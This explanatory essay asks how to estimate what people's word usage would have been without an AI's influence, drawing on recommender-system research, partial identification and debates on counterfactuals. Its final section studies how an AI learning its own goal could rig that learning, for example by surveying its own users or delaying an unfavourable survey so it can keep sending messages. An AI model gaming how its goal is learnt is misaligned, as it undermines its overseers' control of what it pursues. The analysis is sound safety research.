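Sinha and colleagues take the gap between Netflix and MovieLens to mean that Netflix's recommender matched people's true tastes better. If so, the score partly measures how badly recommendations fit people's tastes, and a recommender that pushed people further in directions they already favoured could have a large influence but a low score. Sinha and colleagues were surprised that ratings of alcoholic drinks scored higher than ratings of food, and suggest that shared features, such as a wine's age, may explain it. Tastes that many people share can therefore be mistaken for feedback, much as natural drift can be mistaken for an AI's effect.

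### When the recommender changes what people like

In this model, the recommender adds ratings to the table but never changes what anyone likes. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) makes a similar simplification, since its causal graph has one set of true preferences that affects the ratings at every step. Applied to words, this kind of model would cover a chatbot that puts "delve" into someone's essay, but not a person who picks up "delve" from the chatbot and starts saying it without help.

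Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, allowed the preferences themselves to change. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) describes taking a mechanism for such changes from existing research, for instance on how opinions spread, or learning one from data. Carroll and colleagues learnt theirs from data, but still had to assume how preferences lead to choices.

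Preferences are hidden, and the records show only the lists of items that the recommender offered and what people chose from them. A *choice model* connects the two. Carroll and colleagues used this one:

chance of choosing a kind of item ∝ its share of the list × e^(β × how much the person likes it),

where β measures how consistently people follow their preferences. Suppose 80% of the videos on a woman's list are about cooking, and so are 80% of the ones she picks. By this formula she likes cooking videos no more than the others. If only half the list had been about cooking, the same choices would mean that she likes cooking videos more, by 1.39 units if β is 1 but by only 0.35 if β is 4. The formula thus corrects for what the recommender showed her, but the size of her preference depends on β. Carroll and colleagues argue that without this assumption or another like it, inferring preferences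 and how they change seems too difficult.

They then trained a neural network to predict a person's next preferences from their history of lists and choices. They adjusted the network until the choice model, using the predicted preferences, gave the recorded choices a high probability. The trained network can simulate how people's preferences would develop under a different recommender.

Carroll and colleagues needed a baseline to decide which preference changes are acceptable. Ideally, it would be how preferences change when people know about every item and can choose freely among them. Nobody is in that position, so they used the changes that would occur under a recommender that picks at random, and called these *natural preference shifts*. They present the random recommender as an approximation to having no recommender, although random recommendations influence people too.

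### The simulated test

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated people, whose true preferences they could look up. Each preference was a direction on a circle, and most people started near 130°. With random recommendations, people tended to drift towards 80°. People near 270° chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) moved people towards 270° when it was rewarded only for long-term engagement.

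They trained a second recommender with a penalty for shifting preferences. Its reward was the sum of three scores, which valued the chosen items by the preferences people had at the time (engagement), by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have had under natural shifts. The last two are the *safe-shift metrics*. Carroll and colleagues trained each kind of recommender on the true simulated people and also on the learnt model of them, then scored every recommender in both ways:

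| Trained on | Penalty | Scored with | Engagement | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True users | no | true users | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| True users | no | learnt model | 5.58 | 1.28 | 2.05 | 8.91 |
| True users | yes | true users | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
| True users | yes | learnt model | 5.42 | 5.57 | 3.88 | 14.87 |
| Learnt model | no | true users | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 | 3.36 |
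| Learnt model | no | learnt model | 6.49 | −0.80 | 1.48 | 7.17 |
| Learnt model | yes | true users | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 |
| Learnt model | yes | learnt model | 5.78 | 4.94 | 4.41 | 15.15 |

The penalty worked. It reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28 for recommenders trained on the true users, but raised the sum from 6.33 to 16.05. It was almost as effective for recommenders trained on the learnt model, which is the realistic case because a company can't observe its users' true preferences.

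The learnt model was less reliable for evaluating recommenders. It estimated a sum of 7.17 for the unpenalised recommender trained on it, more than twice the true 3.36, while its scores for the penalised recommenders were slightly too low. It still ranked the penalised recommenders well above the unpenalised ones, a result Carroll and colleagues stress. A correct ranking is enough for choosing between two recommenders, but a deferential goal with a 50% threshold also needs accurate scores. For example, if a rule permitted any recommender that scored above zero by natural preferences, the unpenalised recommender should have failed with its true score of −1.83, but it would have passed with the learnt model's estimate of 1.48.

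The learnt model also scored the unpenalised recommender trained on the true users too highly, so the error doesn't come only from a recommender learning to exploit the model's mistakes. More likely, it arises because unpenalised recommenders lead people into situations that were rare in the model's training data.

Carroll and colleagues also distinguish between predicting how preferences will change if a new recommender takes over today and estimating what they would have been if it had been there from the start. Estimating counterfactual usage requires the second. For this, they inferred each person's initial preferences from later behaviour, then simulated how those preferences would have changed under the new recommender. These estimates were generally somewhat less accurate than predictions of future preferences. The method also lost information, because it recovered people's initial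 preferences but not the other parts of their state that affect how their preferences change.

The simulation favoured the method in two ways. The simulated people made their choices by the same formula that the method assumed, and half the training data came from a recommender that behaved like the random one 80% of the time, so the network had already been trained on much of the natural course it had to predict. Carroll and colleagues tried giving the method wrong values of β, and its estimates stayed close to the best possible ones, but they got worse as the values moved further from the truth, and the formula's shape was never changed. Success in such a test shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not whether real people satisfy them. A simulation can still reveal weaknesses, such as the learnt model's inflated scores.

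### Later tests on real users

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes the general trade-off between simulations and experiments on real users. Simulations can explore what would have happened, but their assumptions may not fit real people. Experiments avoid this problem but are usually short and subject to the platform's policies.

In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Netflix, modelled 35 days of Netflix viewing by about two million people. In their model, a title's appeal to a viewer is the sum of the viewer's taste for it, a bonus if Netflix recommends it, and a random term. Taste and bonus would normally be hard to separate, because Netflix recommends what people already like. But Netflix also varies its recommendations at random to learn from the results, and the researchers used this variation to estimate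 the bonus.

People who see a recommendation for a title are much more likely to watch it than an average viewer who doesn't. According to the model, 51% of this difference comes from Netflix picking people who were more likely to watch the title anyway. Another 7% is the effect a recommendation would have on any viewer, and 42% is the extra effect it has on the people Netflix picks. Replacing the recommender with a random one would reduce the chance that someone watches anything on a given day by 16%.

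They checked the model with a separate experiment, in which Netflix showed some kinds of title more often and others less often to randomly chosen groups of about a million people each. The model's predictions of how viewing would move between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the results. This is much better evidence than a simulation, because real viewers' behaviour could have contradicted the model.

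However, the experiment only tested changes about as large as those Netflix routinely makes. A random recommender would be a much bigger change, and Zielnicki and colleagues note that people would probably trust it less, so the true loss may be above 16%. The model also estimates a viewer's taste from what they have already watched, which past recommendations helped to determine. It can therefore remove the effect of today's recommendations, but its estimate of taste still includes the effect of years of earlier ones. A similar model of conversation might estimate how someone would describe a message today if the AI didn't suggest a word, but not how they would speak if they had never used the AI.

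The choice model can also be wrong. Zielnicki and colleagues use the same basic formula as Carroll and colleagues, the *multinomial logit*. Krause and Oosterhuis (2025), in *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options*, compare it with another model. In their example, both models assign one item an 88.1% chance of being chosen and a second item 11.9%. When a third item joins the list, the logit model assigns the first two 66.5% and 9.0%, while the other model assigns them 70.2% and 5.3%. A researcher who used the wrong model would misjudge how much people liked the second item. In simulations, Krause and Oosterhuis found that existing methods recovered preferences accurately only if their choice model matched the one that generated the choices. Their method learns the choice model from the data and did well in each case. However, it assumes that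 the random part of a choice follows the same distribution for every item, independently of the others.

People may also change their behaviour because of what they believe about the system. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) had 750 people use a music player. Those who read that its algorithm mainly used "likes" and "dislikes" clicked these buttons 1.9 times as often as those who read that it mainly used listening time. In a survey afterwards, nearly half reported adapting their behaviour on real platforms, and some said they ignored things they liked so that they wouldn't get too many similar recommendations. If people knew that their answers to a survey about "manipulation" determined what an AI may send, they could adapt those answers too. Someone who hates tailored messages might call them manipulation to stop them, even if she thinks they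 are only annoying.

### From ratings to words

A researcher could apply the same approach to the personalised message. In the example with five groups of speakers, 16% of the population applied the word before deployment, never used the AI and still apply the word. Another 54% applied it before and did use the AI, and 24% of the population are speakers in this group who still apply it. Assume that each of these exposed speakers had 60 conversations in which the AI called tailored messages friendly reminders, and that each conversation had the same small chance r of making the speaker drop the word. Assume also that natural drift acted independently and that nobody newly took up the word. Then

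counterfactual share = 16% + 24% ÷ (1 − r)^60.

If r is 1%, the share is 60% and the message is forbidden, but if r is 0.5%, the share is 48% and the message is permitted. The formula gives 40% when r is zero, as the drift model does, and 70% when r is about 1.3%, as the AI model does. r can't be higher than that, because more speakers would then have kept the word without the AI than had applied it to begin with. The assumed mechanism reduces a question about a whole society to the value of r, but the survey records don't determine that value.

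An experiment could estimate r for a single conversation. The Netflix study is a good example to follow, because its researchers checked their predictions against randomised changes. But 60 conversations may not be 60 times as likely to persuade someone as one conversation is. The first few might persuade everyone who can be persuaded, or the effect of each might fade within a week, which the experiment with "mug" and "cup" was too short to show.

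Sinha and colleagues' model assumes that the system reinforces patterns that are already strong. This might describe an AI that repeats the most common uses of a word back to people, but not ChatGPT's overuse of a rare word like "delve". A correction designed to shrink strong patterns would leave most of ChatGPT's influence on the use of such words in place.

A random baseline doesn't transfer well to conversation either. Netflix can show a random selection of films, but an AI could hardly hold a conversation by answering at random. A recommender also chooses from a fixed list of items, while an AI can invent new examples and give reasons for using a word differently. A single bonus for "the AI used this word" would therefore leave out much of what the AI does.

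Finally, words spread between people, whereas a person can enjoy a film that nobody else likes. To remove the AI's influence from one speaker's usage, the researcher would also have to model how words spread, and would need to know the strength of both this spread and the AI's influence.

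## What stays undetermined, and whether it can be falsified

Researchers who can't tell how strongly an AI has influenced a word may still be able to rule out some answers. By the causal hierarchy theorem, observations almost never determine what would happen under an intervention, but they can narrow it down. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls a quantity *partially identified* if the observed data are compatible with more than one value. Its *bounds* are the lowest and highest values consistent with the data and the stated assumptions. Starting in the late 1980s, the economist Charles Manski and others developed this idea into a general method, and *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) describes the set of methods that has grown out of it.

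### What the records rule out

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) introduces the method with one of Manski's early examples. A researcher interviews a sample of homeless people and wants to know what share have a home six months later, but she can find only some of them again. Suppose she finds 60%, and half of those, or 30% of the sample, have a home. The 40% she can't find might all have homes or all still be homeless, so the true share lies between 30% and 70%.

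Molinari points out that the outcome a person would have had under a different treatment is missing in the same way. In the manipulation example, the 64% of unexposed speakers who apply the word make up 16% of the population, and they count towards the counterfactual share if nobody's exposure affected anyone else. The records don't show how many of the exposed 75% would have applied the word without exposure, so the counterfactual share could be anywhere from 16%, if none of them would have, to 91%, if all of them would have.

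These are *worst-case bounds*. They are 75 points wide because 75% of the population is exposed. Since the current share is 40%, the AI may have lowered it by as much as 51 points or raised it by as much as 24, so the records alone don't show even the direction of its effect. Molinari notes that worst-case bounds on an average treatment effect always include zero.

A bigger survey wouldn't narrow the range. The sampling error at each end would fall from about two points with 1,000 people to less than a tenth of a point with a million, but the range would still run from 16% to 91%. Only a different kind of data would narrow it.

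If exposed people influenced the unexposed, the range is wider still. Suppose this influence moved the share of unexposed people who apply the word by up to 10 points in either direction. Without the AI, that share would then have been between 54% and 74%, and the bounds become 13.5% and 93.5%.

A wide range can accurately describe what the records show, and it is the starting point for asking which further assumption would settle the question. Some statisticians nevertheless find such wide ranges useless. *A First Course in Causal Inference* reports that Cochran tried worst-case bounds on surveys with missing answers in 1953 and gave them up as too conservative.

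### Which assumption decides the 50% question

Manski's approach is to add assumptions one at a time and report how each changes the range. For the message, some of the options are:

| Assumption added to the records | Counterfactual share | Is the message forbidden? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% to 91% | undecided |
| The AI only ever made people drop the word | 40% to 91% | undecided |
| The AI only ever made people take up the word | 16% to 40% | no |
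| Natural drift from 70% was at most 15 points | 55% to 85% | yes |
| Exposed speakers would have answered like unexposed ones | 64% | yes |

If the AI only ever made people drop the word, then every exposed speaker who applies it today would also have applied it without the AI. These speakers are 24% of the population, so the lower end rises from 16% to 40%. The upper end stays at 91%, because the AI might be the reason that none of the other exposed speakers apply the word. This assumption is quite believable for an AI that keeps calling tailored messages friendly reminders, but it isn't enough to decide whether the message is allowed.

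The opposite assumption does settle the question, in the AI's favour. It could be true, since an AI that often warned its users about scams could have taught them to see manipulation in more places. An estimator who adopted it would get a range entirely below 50%. Nothing in the records contradicts the assumption, so the estimator could truthfully say that the range fits all the data.

The cap on natural drift starts instead from the 70% recorded before deployment. If drift alone could have moved that figure by at most 15 points, the counterfactual share must be between 55% and 85%. The message would be forbidden under any cap of up to 20 points. This range doesn't rely on the unexposed speakers, so it holds even if they have picked up the new usage from their exposed colleagues.

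The dispute therefore depends on whether the word could have lost more than 20 points in three years without the AI. Researchers can collect evidence on that. If people had answered similar questions about a hundred other words in the years before chatbots, researchers could count how many shares moved by more than 20 points in any three years. They would still have to assume that "manipulation" is like those words and that these three years were like earlier ones.

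Molinari's review also covers *intersection bounds*. Suppose the company launched its AI late in one region, for reasons unrelated to how people there talk. Researchers might assume that the counterfactual share is the same in every region. It must then lie where the regions' ranges overlap. If 80% of people in the late region are unexposed and 64% of those apply the word, that region alone gives a range of 51% to 71%, so the message is forbidden.

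If the ranges from two regions didn't overlap, the assumption that both have the same share would have to be false. But data can't refute the assumption that exposed speakers would have answered like unexposed ones. Relying on such an assumption carries a danger that economists saw long ago. Molinari quotes Koopmans and Reiersøl, who warned researchers in 1950 against choosing a model because it makes the quantity they care about identifiable.

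*Instrumental Variables* (2014) praises Manski's approach as principled but observes that two datasets can give the same bounds even though only one of them shows a clear effect on part of the population. For example, an experiment on students might show that the AI makes them stop using a word. That result would matter to anyone judging the AI, but it would hardly change the bounds for the whole country.

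### Priors that the data never correct

A Bayesian reasoner can give a single figure where Manski gives a range, but the figure may come mostly from the prior. Take just the two population shares, 70% before deployment and 40% now. They determine only a sum:

natural drift + AI effect = −30 points.

Suppose a reasoner starts with a normal (bell-shaped) prior for each part, centred on zero, so that rises and falls seem equally likely. She gives drift a standard deviation of 5 points and the AI effect one of 15, meaning that she expects words to move little by themselves and thinks an AI could move them a lot. If she learns the sum exactly, her best estimate of the drift is

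−30 × 5² ÷ (5² + 15²) = −3 points.

She concludes that 67% of people would have called the message manipulation without the AI's influence, so she forbids it. Another reasoner swaps the two standard deviations because he thinks word usage changes readily on its own and chatbots have little effect on it. He estimates the drift at −27 points and the counterfactual share at 43%, so he permits the message.

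Both reasoners are confident, each with a standard deviation of 4.7 points around the estimate. She gives a probability of more than 99.9% that the share is above 50%, while he gives about 93% that it is below. With surveys of 1,000 people at each date, sampling error would usually move either estimate by less than three points. Surveying the whole population would remove that error but still leave the two estimates 24 points apart. We also can't tell from the records whose prior was better, because both priors for the total change were centred on zero with a standard deviation of 15.8 points, which made a fall of 30 points equally surprising to both reasoners.

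With priors of this form, the verdict depends on the ratio of the reasoner's standard deviation for drift to their standard deviation for the AI effect. The message is permitted if that ratio is more than about 1.4. Someone reading only the final estimate would not see the ratio.

This is a general feature of partially identified models. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (2021) splits the prior into one part for what the data can determine and another for the quantity of interest given that. In the example, the first part covers the 30-point fall and the second covers how it divides between drift and the AI. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) explains that no dataset changes the second part. The reasoners' estimates of drift do move, from zero to −3 and −27 points, but only because the data reveal the size of the fall. Once the reasoners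 know that, more data of the same kind won't change their estimates.

In ordinary problems, the prior has little influence once there is enough data. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) contrasts this with partial identification, where the reasoner's probabilities concentrate on the range that the data allow, but within that range they can keep the shape of the prior however large the sample.

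Putting a probability on the assumptions themselves doesn't solve this. Suppose the first reasoner gives a 50% chance that there was no drift and a 50% chance that her original prior for drift is right. After learning the exact fall, she gives the no-drift assumption 46%, and no amount of further data would change that. In the cases it studies, *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* also finds that an assumption that would identify the answer never becomes certainly true or certainly false.

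For the part that data can't revise, Molinari describes a proposal by Kitagawa and Giacomini to use every prior compatible with the identified range, rather than a single one, and to report all the resulting estimates. If we use the unexposed figure and assume only that there is no interference, those estimates run from 16% to 91%, the same as Manski's bounds. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) develops Bayesian counterparts to the standard ways of estimating these ranges.

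I think it is better, where possible, to base the prior on evidence from elsewhere. The history of other words could show whether drift of 5 or 15 points is more realistic. It is much less useful for estimating the AI effect, because there have been few comparable AIs.

### Three kinds of unfalsifiable claim

Critics may object that a claim such as "70% of people would have called this manipulation without the AI" is unfalsifiable. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must make predictions that observation could contradict, and they may say this claim makes none. "Unfalsifiable" can mean several things, which have different consequences for a goal based on counterfactual usage.

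A claim may be unfalsifiable with the existing records but testable with better data. The drift model and the AI model both fitted every answer that the five groups of speakers gave, so reanalysing those answers cannot distinguish between them. An experiment that withheld the AI from randomly chosen people could have done so, provided that other people's exposure to the AI did not affect how the chosen people used their words.

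A claim may also be untestable because the event it concerns happened once and reached everyone. Researchers cannot release ChatGPT into the English of 2022 again, or find a large English-speaking community that it has not influenced. The claim about what people would have said without it is still meaningful, and researchers could have arranged a comparison before the release, but it is now too late to do so.

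Researchers can still test the method behind such a claim. Dawid (2004), in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, argues that we can test probabilities against observations in bulk, but not one by one. A forecaster who keeps saying "70%" is discredited if the event happens only half the time in the long run. Likewise, if a method gives 90% ranges for the future usage of 200 words in years without AI, about 180 of those ranges should be right. If only 120 are, nobody should trust the method's projection for "manipulation". If the method passes, researchers have good grounds for believing its estimates of natural drift, although something other than the AI could still have changed how people used this word in these years.

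Other claims would remain untestable whatever experiment anyone ran. Suppose researchers randomly divide a large population, prevent any contact between the two halves, and find that 64% apply the word without the AI and 40% with it. How many people did the AI cause to drop the word? Both columns below fit the results exactly:

| Speakers | Fewest possible drops | Most possible drops |
|---|---|---|
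| Would apply the word with or without the AI | 40% | 4% |
| Would apply it only without the AI | 24% | 60% |
| Would apply it only with the AI | 0% | 36% |
| Would not apply it either way | 36% | 0% |

In both columns, the first two rows add up to 64% and the first and third add up to 40%, so the share of people whom the AI made drop the word could be anything from 24% to 60%. A larger experiment would not narrow this range, because it would still show only one answer per person. If we assume that the AI never made anyone take up the word, the share is exactly 24%. The experiment could refute that assumption by finding a group, such as lawyers, that applies the word more often with the AI than without it, but finding no such group wouldn't prove the assumption.

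### Dawid's case against counterfactuals

Philip Dawid, a statistician, thinks that claims of this last kind have no place in science. His 2004 article makes the case with a headache, which may last one length of time if he takes aspirin and another if he doesn't. In outline, the argument is:

1. A theory may use terms that nobody can observe, but only what it says about observable quantities has empirical meaning.
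2. Dawid can observe how long the headache lasts with aspirin, or how long it lasts without, by taking the pill or leaving it.
3. He can never observe the difference between the two, since he can't both take the pill and not take it.
4. Two models can therefore agree about everything observable and still disagree about that difference.
5. Only further assumptions that are just as arbitrary and unfalsifiable, such as that aspirin has the same effect on everyone, can decide between the models.

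Dawid concludes that much of causal inference is "fundamentally metaphysical". In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), he says of the answers such inference gives that "really you're just getting out some arbitrary assumptions you put in".

He still accepts some causal questions, which he would answer by comparing *regimes*, such as making patients take aspirin, making them go without, and letting them choose. A causal theory specifies which probabilities stay the same across regimes, and researchers can test it by comparing frequencies. In the interview he separates counterfactuals from hypotheticals, which he regards as a kind of forecasting. "How long will my headache last if I take aspirin?" is a hypothetical, and so is "How many people will apply this word if we don't release the AI?"

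Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, replies to Dawid that ordinary scientific laws routinely imply counterfactual claims. Ohm's law gives the voltage there would have been across a resistor if the current had been twice as large. Nobody can measure both currents at the same moment, but engineers test the law constantly. Pearl also thinks Dawid would ban too many concepts. He argues that empiricists should insist on testable questions but may use any concepts that help answer them, just as accountants use negative numbers although nobody has seen a negative quantity by itself.

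The comparison with Ohm's law helps justify many counterfactuals, but it works best for things that happen repeatedly. An engineer can test many currents in many resistors, but we can observe a language over a given three years only once.

Pearl also argues, against Dawid, that a conclusion's untested assumptions matter only if the conclusion has practical consequences, and that we can then test those assumptions by seeing whether decisions based on them turn out well. For example, if aspirin was the reason some people's headaches went away, those people should benefit from it more often than average next time.

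Researchers can observe the same person with and without aspirin in turn, because headaches come back and aspirin wears off. This method works less well for words, because a speaker who has talked to the AI for three years can't return to her earlier state by giving it up for a week.

A claim can have practical consequences and still be untestable. Suppose a court orders the company that made the AI to pay £10 to each person whom the AI caused to drop the word. In a population of one million, the total is between £2.4 million and £6 million. The difference matters a great deal to the company, but no later observation would show which amount was right. Dawid (2014) concedes that some counterfactual logic appears unavoidable when the question is what caused an outcome that has already happened, as when a court assigns blame. He thinks researchers have underrated how hard such questions are.

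Other replies defend counterfactuals as tools. James Robins and Sander Greenland, whose response follows Pearl's *Comment* (2000) in the same journal, argue that Dawid focuses too narrowly on perfect experiments. They say researchers can't do without counterfactuals, or something logically equivalent, when people choose their own treatment or don't follow the one they were assigned.

*What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) adds that only someone who takes counterfactuals seriously can work out which ones are testable and what assumptions would make the others testable. It also says that data can settle every counterfactual in a linear model. This doesn't help identify who dropped the word, because in a simple linear model the AI would change everyone's answer by the same amount. Each person's answer is yes or no, so no one's can fall by 24 points.

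The dispute has never been settled. In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, Dawid (2022) was still answering Pearl, and wrote that he had pursued his own approach "pretty much single-handedly".

For a deferential goal with a 50% threshold, most of this dispute doesn't matter. The goal depends on the share of people who would apply the word if nobody had the AI. That share is a frequency under one regime, which Dawid's own approach allows, and it doesn't require any one person's answers both with and without the AI. The practical obstacles to estimating it are poor records and a release that reached everyone. Dawid's objection would apply to a goal of never making anyone drop a word they would otherwise have kept. It would also apply to a goal of removing only the AI's influence on people's criteria, because nobody is ever in the state of mind that goal describes.

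### Why behaviour does not settle what people value

If a designer tries to avoid the question of usage by having the AI work out what people care about when they object to manipulation, a deeper version of the same problem arises, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a *reward function*, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which contains all of the person's biases and mistakes and turns those wants into actions. An observer sees the actions but not the reward function or the planner.

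Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any behaviour, because a planner could ignore the reward function and always produce exactly the actions the person takes. The theorem holds even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer can't help.

The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together, and find that this favours the wrong explanations. Three absurd ones are about as short as any that fit:

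- The person wants nothing, and simply behaves this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and always succeeds.
- The person wants the opposite of everything they do, and always fails.

Each of these explanations needs little more than a list of what the person does. Reversing both parts of any explanation, what the person wants and how they act on it, also provably gives another that fits equally well and is almost as short. So if the behaviour fits someone who hates being manipulated and mostly avoids it, it also fits someone who loves being manipulated and is bad at arranging it.

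These results depend on the programming language being a reasonable one, since someone could design a language in which the true explanation is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that any sensible explanation will be longer than the absurd ones, because it has to include the details of people's biases. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and a full explanation would have to account for why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

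An AI could measure usage perfectly, with and without its own influence, and still not know what people value. The speakers who stopped calling the message manipulation after talking to the AI may now use the word just as they want to. Or they may still care about what they cared about before, and the AI has made them worse at noticing it. Both explanations can predict everything these speakers will ever say. The first is probably shorter, because it doesn't have to describe a mistake, so an AI that preferred simple explanations would tend to accept the usage it had produced.

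Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge what others want and when they are mistaken, and often agree. They infer that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They argue that nobody could have learnt these assumptions from observation alone. One such assumption is that people judge a sales message best when they are calm and nobody is trying to sell them anything. Most people would accept this, but an AI can't derive it from records of what people do, so someone has to build it in.

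## Whether the AI can steer the estimate in its own favour

If an AI estimates counterfactual usage for its own goal, it has to supply the assumptions that the records leave open, and it gains or loses by the result. The worry that it will favour itself rests on three premises:

1. The estimate decides what the AI may do.
2. The records fit more than one estimate.
3. Something selects among those estimates by how much the AI gains from them.

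If all three hold, the AI's estimates will tend to be self-serving.

The AI may send the personalised message if the counterfactual share is 40% but not if it is 70%, so the estimate determines what the AI may do. The records leave the share uncertain, with worst-case bounds of 16% and 91%. The AI can use that uncertainty in its favour only if the range includes both shares that would allow the message and shares that would not. In the region where the company launched late, the range was 51% to 71%, and the message would not be allowed at any share in that range.

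The premise about selection is harder to judge, because selection could happen in several ways. An AI might act to change what it later learns about its goal. Its training might have favoured convenient assumptions, or it might gather or misread evidence in a way that suits it. Most of the theory concerns the first of these.

### A child who asks a parent about careers

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their goal while acting on it. As the paper defines it, a learning rule gives the probability of each possible reward function after any complete history of what the agent did and saw.

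Their running example is a child choosing between banking and medicine. The child can ask one parent and takes the answer as final. A child who has learnt to want to be a banker gets 10 points, and one who has learnt to want to be a doctor gets 1, because banking is the easier goal. Whether the child learns anything depends on how the parents would answer:

| How the parents would answer | If the child asks the mother | If the child asks the father | The rule is |
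|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | banker or doctor, 50% each | banker or doctor, 50% each | uninfluenceable |
| Each answers independently, with either answer equally likely | banker or doctor, 50% each | banker or doctor, 50% each | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother says banker, the father says doctor | banker | doctor | riggable |

A rule is *riggable* if the expected reward function depends on what the agent does. In the last row, the child's choice of parent determines the career, so the child asks the mother and gets 10 points. The child would still ask her if doing so lost a point under either goal, since 9 is more than 1. But a child with a fixed goal, whether banking or medicine, would do better to ask the father and keep that point. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable rule can lead to this kind of waste if the reward functions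 are suitably relabelled.

A survey rule can be riggable in the same way. Suppose the AI takes "manipulation" to mean whatever the next group it surveys says it means. Among people who have never used the AI, 64% call the message manipulation, but among its users only 32% do. An AI that knows these figures can make the message permissible by surveying its users.

A rule is *unriggable* if the expected reward function is the same whatever the agent does. In the first two rows, the child can expect an even chance of either career from either parent.

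To be *uninfluenceable*, a rule must only learn facts that the agent's actions cannot change. Formally, there must be probabilities P(R | world) such that

P(R | history) = sum over possible worlds of P(R | world) × P(world | history).

The agent's actions can affect which worlds it thinks are likely, but not which goal is right in each one. When the parents always agree, there are two possible worlds, and asking either parent reveals which one the child is in.

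Independent parents fail this test. Consider the world in which the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". A child who asks the mother becomes certain that banking is the right goal, so it must be the right goal in every world that fits her answer, including this one. By the same reasoning, a child who asks the father would show that medicine is the right goal in this world, which contradicts the first conclusion.

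### What the theorem does and doesn't guarantee

An unriggable rule can still reward bad behaviour. Suppose an agent is about to play chess. A coin toss decides whether it plays White or Black, and it earns a point if it wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it earns the point if it loses. With or without the swap, it has an even chance of being rewarded for a White win, so the rule is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

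Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable rule is unriggable. They also prove that, if we allow a large enough set of possible worlds, every unriggable rule has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function after every history. The agent's best behaviour is the same under both rules.

For the independent parents, the counterpart looks odd because it involves a goal that nobody asking for career advice has in mind. If both parents would say banker, the right goal is 1.5 times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. If both would say doctor, the weights are reversed, and if they would disagree, each reward gets a weight of a half. On average, these weights reproduce the child's original rule. When the mother says banker, the father is equally likely to agree or disagree, so the expected weight is (1.5 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 1 for banking and (−0.5 + 0.5) ÷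 2 = 0 for medicine.

The theorem also implies that some uninfluenceable rule would make the chess player lose on purpose. So the designer has to choose the right facts for the AI to learn about, as well as ensure that the AI can't influence them.

### The envelope and the default policy

Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions to a new AI:

- Maximise the reward that someone wrote in this envelope an hour ago.
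- Maximise the reward that someone will write in this envelope an hour from now.
- Maximise the reward that someone would have written in this envelope an hour from now if we had not turned you on.

The instruction about an hour ago is uninfluenceable because the AI can't change what is already in the envelope. The instruction about an hour from now is highly riggable because the AI can write its own note. The counterfactual instruction is uninfluenceable because, although the AI can still put a note in the envelope, that note is not evidence of what someone would have written without it.

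They generalise this into a construction that makes any learning rule uninfluenceable. The designer picks a *default policy*, a fixed way of behaving that the AI doesn't optimise. For each possible world, the AI then works out what the original rule would have learnt under that policy:

P(R | world) = sum over histories of P(history | default policy, world) × P(R | history).

The AI's actual behaviour doesn't appear in this formula. In the manipulation example, the original rule could be a survey of everyone today, and the default policy could be never to talk to anyone. The survey would then give 40% if the drift model is true and 70% if the AI model is true. This construction therefore makes counterfactual usage the AI's goal.

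### Two agents on a grid

Armstrong and colleagues test the rules by putting the career example on a small grid. The money is one square north of the agent's starting position, the stethoscope is one square south, the father is one square west, and the mother is two squares east. An agent whose goal is to be a banker gets a reward of 10 for reaching the money, and one whose goal is to be a doctor gets 1 for reaching the stethoscope. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1.

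The ordinary agent adopts the goal named by the first parent it visits and gives each goal a probability of a half until then. The counterfactual agent has a default policy of walking straight to the mother, so its goal is whatever she would say. Both learnt by trial and error. The table gives the value of each agent's best policy:

| How the parents would answer | Ordinary agent, by its own rule | Ordinary agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent, by the mother's answer |
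|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independently | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When both parents would say doctor, the ordinary agent avoids asking them. Until it asks, it counts half of the banker's reward, so it takes the money and scores 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Under the goal that either parent would have given it, it scores −0.1, because it gets no reward and loses 0.1 for the move. An AI that expected an unfavourable survey result could similarly delay the survey and keep sending messages.

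When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the ordinary agent makes an unnecessary trip to hear an answer it can already predict, because its rule counts only the visit. When the parents answer independently, the agent asks the father because he is nearer, even though the mother's answer is correct. The parents disagree half the time, and the agent then pursues the wrong career.

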